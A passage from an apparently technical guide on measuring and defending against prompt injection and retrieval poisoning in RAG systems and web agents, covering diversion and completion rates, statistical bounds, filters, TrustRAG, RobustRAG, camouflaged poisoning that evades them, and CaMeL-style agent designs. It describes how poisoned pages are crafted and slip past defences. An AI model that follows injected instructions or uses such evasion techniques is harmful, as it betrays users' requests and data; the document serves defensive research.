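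They measured success twice. A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions to decide whether the injection had diverted it from the user's request, and a program checked whether the site ended up in the state the attacker wanted. Diversion ranged from 17% to 86% across the set-ups, and completion from 0% to 17%. Four of them show the pattern:

| Agent | Diverted | Completed the attacker's goal | Completed the user's request |
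|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with page text and screenshots | 43% | 4% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with screenshots | 54% | 4% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini, trained on an instruction hierarchy | 54% | 0% | 30% |
| o1, trained on an instruction hierarchy | 86% | 17% | 70% |

GPT-4o mini started more than half of the attacks but completed none, and it also failed at most of the user's requests. Evtimov and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that it often got confused after following the injection, for example by clicking on something irrelevant. They call this "security through incompetence". All these models are now old, and this protection should weaken as agents get better at completing the tasks they start. The most capable model in the table already had the highest completion rate.

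Testers should measure diversion to learn whether a model follows instructions in web pages, and completion to learn how much damage today's system would do. The injection rate defined earlier counts only the attacker's intended outcome, so evaluations of agents should also report the diversion rate. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) takes the cautious approach of counting any diversion in WASP as a successful attack.

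Some WASP tests may underestimate the danger because the agent can complete its task without paying attention to the hostile text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that an agent can post a fixed comment on a GitLab issue without reading the description that contains the injection. The paper's replacement task makes the comment depend on the description's contents, so the agent has to read the description.

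The type of goal matters as much as the stopping point. In tests by Ying and colleagues, instructions to output a particular string fully succeeded in 35.7% of runs, while instructions to perform an action, such as sending an e-mail, did so in 2.5%. Only three of the 35 attack goals asked for a string, but they produced more than half of all successes. The overall rate was 5.3%, and adding a few more string goals would have raised it without any change in the agent.

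Those figures come from a language model that judged each run. A second judge, a fixed set of rules, gave a similar rate of full success (5.6%) but a lower rate of partial compliance (2.0%, compared with 7.3% for the language model). The choice of judge therefore matters most for attacks that influence an agent without achieving their goal.

### What zero successes can show

If an attack has a true success rate of p and the tester makes n independent attempts, the chance of seeing no success at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

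upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Zhou and colleagues confirmed no hijacks in 104 exposed cases. This puts a one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.8% on the hijack rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one hijack more than 95% of the time. The bound assumes that the cases are independent and that the scoring is right.

Neither assumption is safe here. The 104 cases used only 90 different questions, and with n = 90 the bound rises to 3.3%. They also used only 13 categories of injected instruction. In the extreme case where a model either always or never obeys the instructions in a given category, there were only 13 independent trials, and the bound would be about 21%. The correct bound is probably between these two values. If the four unresolved cases in each condition were all hijacks, the observed rate would be 3.8% and the upper bound about 8.6%, even if all 104 cases were independent.

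| Independent cases without a success | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The number of cases needed depends on which rate the tester is estimating. Suppose an attack never succeeds on 1,000 questions, but the passage reaches the prompt for only 100 of them. The upper bound on end-to-end success is 0.3%, but the upper bound on the injection rate is 3.0%, because only 100 cases tested the model's resistance. If the passage never reaches the prompt, the test does not measure that resistance at all.

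Testing more cases narrows the bound on the success rate only for the kind of attack tested. Three thousand failures of one weak payload are little evidence that a better one would fail.

### A reporting checklist

A report on a poisoning test should give:

- the number of questions, distinct payloads, planted passages per question and attempts per case
- the retrieval rate and the exposure rate, counting a case as exposed only if the false claim or instruction itself reached the prompt
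- the injection rate with the passage forced into the prompt, and again among naturally exposed cases
- end-to-end success beside the clean baseline
- prevented and introduced failures for each defence, on the same questions
- refusals and correct answers, separately for clean and poisoned questions
- the scoring rule, the number of uncertain labels and the agreement with human readers
- results with and without extra places for the poisoned passages
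- for agents, how often they started the attacker's task and how often they finished it
- an upper bound wherever the count is zero

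## Where should a defence act?

A developer who measures exposure and injection separately can also see which rate a defence needs to lower. A filter between search and prompt lowers the exposure rate. Training a model on an instruction hierarchy lowers the injection rate, and combining the retrieved passages differently can lower it too. If the model is an agent, software can also block a harmful action after the model has tried to take it. The choice of defence depends as much on the payload as on the stage, because some defences that stop an injected instruction do nothing about a false fact.

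### Keeping the page out of the prompt

SearchInject, the source of the 104 cases without a confirmed hijack, is mainly a test of a filter. Zhou, Jing and colleagues planted pages carrying instructions in a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. Some pages repeated the question's main words in the title, and some opened with a summary written for the question. Others copied most of a genuine abstract or hid search terms in their metadata. For each question, the filter takes the 100 best-ranked candidates and gives each one a risk score:

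s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

r is the page's relevance to the question, a measures signs of search manipulation (such as repeated terms and copied text), and i measures how much the wording resembles an instruction. The two products let the warning signs count differently on a highly relevant page. The weights b and β₁ to β₅ come from labelled examples, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

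The researchers set the threshold on a separate group of questions, choosing the value that caught the most planted pages while removing no more than 0.5% of clean candidates. That value, 0.974, caught 80% of the planted pages in that group. The system withholds any page that scores higher and goes down the list until it has ten accepted pages or runs out of candidates. This refilling keeps the prompt from getting shorter each time the filter removes a page, but it can also bring in a planted page that ranked below tenth and scored under the threshold.

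The main test used 300 new questions and all four kinds of page. With a hybrid search, which averages a keyword score and a score from an older method of comparing meanings, exposure fell from 92% to 15%. On a clean collection, ranking quality fell only slightly, from 0.4606 to 0.4593 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. The filter removed 0.62% of clean candidates, slightly above the intended limit. Even with an average this low, the filter could repeatedly remove pages from the same publisher.

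Combining the signals seems to have kept the loss of ranking quality small. A version that used only signs of manipulation reduced exposure to 14%, averaged over three search methods, but lowered ranking quality by 0.11. A version that used only the wording of instructions lowered ranking quality little but left exposure at 42%. The full filter reduced exposure to 15% and lowered ranking quality by about 0.001. The comparison is rough because the three versions removed clean pages at different rates.

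All four kinds of page also appeared in the training data, and nobody rewrote a page after the filter caught it, so the reduction applies to known tricks. The search methods were also simpler than the embedding models in most current systems.

If the injection rate stayed the same, cutting exposure by 84% would also cut successful attacks by 84%. The follow-up with the two small models can't confirm this, because although the filter removed 83 of the 104 planted pages, there were no confirmed hijacks to prevent. Hijacks were unlikely because the models ran in a compressed form, each source was cut to 450 characters, and the models had to fit a verdict on the claim and an explanation into at most 128 tokens. Some outputs looked like failed attempts at the injected task. With a payload that worked 20% of the time, the same 104 cases would have produced about 21 hijacks, enough to show whether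 the filter prevented most of them.

Developers can also make the search harder to exploit by using cosine similarity instead of a dot product. The similarity formula in the first section is a dot product, which grows when the numbers in an embedding are larger. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both embeddings, so only their direction counts. Zhang and colleagues found that search by dot product was particularly vulnerable to poisoning, because it gives the attacker more ways to raise a passage's score.

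### The pages that get through

A filter usually catches some kinds of poisoned page more often than others. Suppose 10,000 poisoned pages reach the prompt in a system without a filter. Of these, 80% are overt, with blunt commands that the model obeys 1% of the time. The other 20% blend in with ordinary text and succeed 20% of the time. Suppose an added filter then removes 95% of the overt pages and 30% of those that blend in.

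| | Pages in prompt before | Successes before | Pages in prompt after | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 8,000 | 80 | 400 | 4 |
| Blend in | 2,000 | 400 | 1,400 | 280 |
| Total | 10,000 | 480 | 1,800 | 284 |

The filter cuts exposure by 82% but successful attacks by only 41%. The injection rate among the pages that get through rises from 4.8% to 15.8%, although the model hasn't changed. A team that reported only the fall in exposure would therefore claim twice the benefit it had achieved, while one that looked only at the injection rate might conclude that the filter had made the system worse.

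In SearchInject, too, some kinds of page were more likely than others to survive the filter. With the hybrid search, pages that opened with a summary for the question reached the prompt in 23% of cases, compared with 8% for those that repeated words in the title. The rates varied even more by type of instruction. Instructions phrased like questions about sentiment got through in 50% of cases and conversational requests in 48%, compared with an average of 15% for all instructions. Zhou, Jing and colleagues list five types with high exposure. If the 13 types in the test were equally common, those five would account for about 96% of the remaining exposure.

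None of the instructions in the follow-up produced a confirmed hijack, so it is unknown whether these survivors are also the most effective. In the public e-mail contest, the detectors caught a larger share of the attacks that would have succeeded than of the others, the reverse of the invented example. The result can go either way, depending on whether the features that expose a page to the detector are also the ones that influence the model, so a developer has to measure how many attacks succeed with and without the filter.

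### Looking for clusters of copies

An attacker who plants several passages for one question often produces near-copies. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) treats this similarity as a warning sign. It first uses k-means clustering to divide the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings, then removes a group if it is unusually tight. A second measure, based on shared wording, protects groups that contain a single planted passage alongside genuine ones from removal. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes another filter that relies on planted passages forming tight clusters.

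In the second stage, the model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the remaining passages and discards conflicting material. It then answers from whichever source it judges more reliable. The first stage therefore lowers exposure, and the second lowers the injection rate.

The table shows how often the attack by Zou and colleagues succeeded on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, at the lowest and highest of five doses:

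| | One planted passage | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73% | 98% |
| Clustering only | 50% | 6% |
| Both stages | 9% | 2% |

Clustering accounted for most of the protection at the highest dose but much less against a single passage, because a single passage has no copies to cluster with. Dahal and Xiong's two detectors had the opposite weakness, catching nearly all successful attacks with one planted passage but none with five.

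Against a single passage, the second stage makes most of the difference, and it relies on what the model learned in training. Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of the questions from Natural Questions correctly without retrieval, which makes the dataset a favourable test. With TrustRAG, accuracy on the clean collection rose from 71% to 82%.

A fairer test of the cost needs questions that the model can't answer from memory. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, used NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events, with the same model and no attack:

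| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without retrieval | 3% | 37% |
| Correct with ordinary RAG | 29% | 49% |
| Correct with TrustRAG | 6% | 44% |
| Retrieved passages that TrustRAG removed | 91% | 13% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed almost everything that had been retrieved, which eliminated most of the benefit of retrieval. Jung and colleagues tried clustering thresholds from 0.10 to 0.99, and accuracy never exceeded 13%. A company that uses RAG to answer questions about its own contracts or projects is closer to NeoQA than to HotpotQA, because the model never saw those documents in training.

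### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG leaves the poisoned passage in place and limits how much it can affect the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, have the model answer the question from each passage alone, or from small groups of passages. In the keyword version, software counts how many of the answers contain each keyword, ignoring answers of "I don't know". If n answers remain, a keyword survives only if its count is at least

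min(0.2n, 3)

The model then writes the final answer from the surviving keywords, without seeing any of the passages again.

Suppose the search returns ten passages for the question about OpenAI's CEO, and eight of them produce an answer. The threshold is 1.6, so a name must appear in at least two answers. The real CEO's name appears in five and is kept. "Tim Cook" appears only in the answer from the poisoned passage and is discarded, however persuasive that passage is. But if only three passages produce an answer, the threshold falls to 0.6, and one mention is enough for Tim Cook's name to reach the final step.

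This design allows a guarantee that none of the filters discussed so far can give, even against an attacker who chooses the content and position of k′ poisoned passages and knows everything about the defence. In the simplest case, a majority vote decides the answer to a multiple-choice question. If the winning answer leads by more than k′ votes among the clean passages that must remain in the list, k′ extra votes can't change the result.

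Checking keywords takes more work. Some keywords have enough mentions in the clean answers to be kept whatever the attacker does, and others have so few that k′ extra mentions would not be enough to keep them. The attacker controls only those in between. The researchers had the model answer from every possible combination of these keywords and counted a question as certified only if every answer was correct.

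With one of ten passages poisoned, this defence certified 69–71% of multiple-choice questions for two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. For short-answer questions, it certified 26–38%, while accuracy without an attack was 53–71%, so the guarantee covered roughly half of the short answers that the system got right. Actual attacks, including those with injected instructions, succeeded on at most 15% of short-answer questions. An injected instruction can directly change only the answer drawn from its own passage, because the model reads each passage separately.

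The guarantee holds only if the useful genuine passages outnumber the poisoned ones. With five of ten passages poisoned, the certified share fell to zero. Xiang and colleagues consider a small number of poisoned passages realistic for web search, where an attacker would struggle to take over most of the top results. It is less realistic for a small wiki that anyone can edit. The method suits questions that a single passage can answer. If a question requires one fact from each of two documents, the model may answer "I don't know" for each document.

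Studies disagree on how much the defence slows answers and lowers accuracy. Xiang and colleagues found that it took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, and that its keyword method lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions only from 57% to 56%. Zhou, Lee and colleagues, who tested it as a rival to TrustRAG, found that it took 11 to 12 times as long and lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the same question set from 76% to 45%.

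Differences between the document collections may explain part of the gap in accuracy. Xiang and colleagues retrieved passages with Google, which often returns several pages with the same answer. The standard Wikipedia collection usually provides only one, so the keyword count has few repeated answers to count. The time a system takes depends on whether it runs the separate calls in parallel. A developer would have to measure accuracy and time on their own documents.

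### False claims in ordinary-looking text

Each of these defences relies on a property of the planted text or the number of copies, and an attacker can change both. Jung and colleagues' attack plants ten documents per question, each combining accurate, relevant text with the false claim. None of the documents repeats the user's question, and they differ enough to avoid forming a tight cluster. The table compares the attack's success rate with that of Zou and colleagues' attack, using Llama 3.1 8B and 1,000 questions from each set.

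| Defence | HotpotQA, Zou and colleagues | HotpotQA, CamoDocs | Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues | Natural Questions, CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove passages that contain the question | 8% | 75% | 7% | 40% |
| Language model as filter | 60% | 71% | 58% | 36% |
| Reranking | 62% | 62% | 65% | 47% |
| RobustRAG | 53% | 53% | 41% | 25% |
| TrustRAG | 8% | 29% | 6% | 9% |

Removing passages that contain the user's question takes very little computation and stopped the older attack almost completely, but it did little against poisoned documents without the question. TrustRAG worked best, but on HotpotQA the camouflaged attack still succeeded more than three times as often as the older one. RobustRAG did poorly against both attacks, as expected when poisoned passages outnumber genuine ones.

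The camouflage also weakened the attack against some defences. On Natural Questions, the older attack was more successful against three of the five defences in the table. When Jung and colleagues added the question to their own documents, success against the language-model filter rose from 36% to 62%, but success against the filter for copied questions fell from 40% to 7%. A filter that takes little compute can therefore be worth having even if attackers know about it, because avoiding it may force them to write passages that the search finds less often. The study doesn't report retrieval rates for these tests, so it is unclear how much of the drop in success was due to poorer retrieval.

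CamoDocs also worked against newer models. On HotpotQA with TrustRAG, it succeeded on 24% of questions with GPT-5.4 mini and 8% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With the language-model filter instead of TrustRAG, the rates were 70% and 68%. In all of these tests, the attacker could plant ten documents per question, so the results are weaker evidence about an outsider who can get only one into the collection.

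Zhang and colleagues compared seven defences and reached a similar conclusion. Methods that tried to detect poisoned passages had a negligible effect on most attacks. Methods that combined detection with other measures did better but gave only partial protection. Paraphrasing the question or looking for improbable wording is no more reliable when the planted text is fluent and on topic.

### Limiting what the model can do

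An agent's actions pass through ordinary software, which can refuse them whatever the hostile text said. For agents, the end-to-end rate splits into three parts:

share of requests that end in harm = exposure rate × diversion rate × completion rate

The completion rate here is the share of diverted cases in which the agent finishes the attacker's task. For the o1 agent in the WASP tests, it was about 20% (17/86). Limits on the agent's actions are meant to lower this rate without relying on the agent to get confused.

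The simplest limit is to give the agent fewer tools. An assistant that only summarises e-mails doesn't need to send them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) mentions a version in which the model names the tools it needs before it starts, and software disables the rest. This doesn't help if the user's task and the attacker's require the same tool. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, an agent with permission to send e-mail can still leak data in a plausible message. Restricting the data the agent can read reduces what it could leak.

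Asking the user to confirm each sensitive action handles some of these cases. It also slows the agent down, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. A useful request would show where the details came from. "Send the floor plan to this address, which appears only in an e-mail received today" gives the user more to judge than "Send e-mail?"

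Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer designs in which text from outside can't determine which actions the model takes. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. In the design they call plan-then-execute, the model commits to two steps before it reads anything untrusted. It will read the calendar, then send one e-mail to the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or a step, but it can still change the e-mail's content.

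Another design resembles RobustRAG in handling each document separately. For example, an agent looking for this month's invoices gives each file to a separate model that has no tools and can only report whether the file is an invoice. The most a hostile file can cause is a wrong report that it is an invoice. The models must have no tools because voting can override one hijacked answer, as in RobustRAG, but cannot undo an e-mail that a hijacked model has already sent.

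Many tasks need more than a yes or no from the untrusted text. The dual-model design, proposed by the programmer Simon Willison, divides the work between a privileged model that plans and uses tools and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an e-mail address, the privileged model gets only a variable name for it. The privileged model can tell the software to send a message to the address stored under that name, but it never sees the stored text, so it can't read any instruction hidden there.

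An attacker who can't change the plan may still be able to change the contents, for example by replacing the address with their own. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, guards against this by recording where each value came from and who may read it. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLoT*, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, which an interpreter runs. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the values against a set of rules. A rule might forbid sending a private document to an address taken from an untrusted e-mail.

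In the office-move example, if the user asked only for a summary, the program contains no step that sends anything, so the request for the floor plan has no effect. If the user asked the assistant to send the company the floor plan, the program contains that step, but the address comes from the e-mail, which is an untrusted source. The rule stops the message whether the company or an attacker wrote the e-mail. The user then has to confirm the address or supply it from a trusted contact list.

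Planning is harder if the user asks the assistant to deal with whatever the company needs, because the e-mail determines the task and nobody can write the full plan before reading it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept that agents built to their designs cannot carry out arbitrary tasks. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model.

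Such a defence may reduce task performance only modestly when the agent can plan the task. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injection attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, with comparable task performance. This is a second-hand summary, and the result depends on how many of the benchmark's tasks let untrusted text determine the next step.

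CaMeL checks each action as it comes up, so a long task can fail near the end. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any tool runs. This check can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program breaks a rule, the model gets a description of the failure and can revise its plan. The check simplifies loops in the program, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

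These protections also assume that the user's own message is trustworthy. They therefore fail if a RAG system pastes retrieved chunks into that message.

### When the answer itself is the harm

Limits on actions offer little protection against the Tim Cook paragraph. A user who asks for the name of OpenAI's CEO wants the system to read the retrieved pages and report what they contain. The system can follow its plan exactly, use only permitted tools and still give the wrong name. CaMeL could record that the name came from an untrusted page, but most of the information people search for also comes from untrusted pages.

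Naming the source page in an answer can help a user notice that a surprising appointment appears only on an unfamiliar site. The user has to check the source, though, and an attacker can imitate a news report. Naming the page is most useful when the system can also show who edited it and when it first appeared.

An independent second source also helps. Extra accurate passages made false ones much less effective in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, and RobustRAG offers a guarantee based on the same principle. Neither helps when only one genuine document contains the answer, which is common in a company's own files. In that case, controls on who can add or edit documents matter more than anything done after retrieval, provided that those controls cover every route into the prompt, including routes like the graph of facts in the building-rules system.

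The table matches the main combinations of payload and setting to the defences that suit them.

| Payload and setting | Defences | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Several false passages about a fact the model already knows | Clustering, then a comparison with the model's own knowledge | Zhou, Lee and colleagues: success fell from 98% to 2%. Jung and colleagues: camouflaged text still succeeded on 29% of HotpotQA questions |
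| One false passage among many accurate ones | Separate answers from each passage, then a count of keywords | Xiang and colleagues: guaranteed correct answers to 26–38% of short-answer questions with one of ten passages poisoned |
| False passage about a new or private fact | Control over who can add documents, visible sources, a second independent source | Mostly indirect. Jung and colleagues: TrustRAG cut accuracy on fictional events from 29% to 6%, so the model's own knowledge is a poor substitute |
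| Instruction, in a system that only answers questions | Filter before the prompt, instruction-hierarchy training | Zhou, Jing and colleagues: exposure fell from 92% to 15%, with no evidence on hijacks. Wallace and colleagues: training improved resistance |
| Instruction, to an agent that can plan its task in advance | Few tools, a fixed plan, checks on where values came from | The design rules out new steps. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*: CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in one benchmark |
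| Instruction, to an agent whose task depends on requests in retrieved text | Narrow access to data, confirmation that includes the source of the request | Argument, not measurement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues: tired users may approve unsafe actions |
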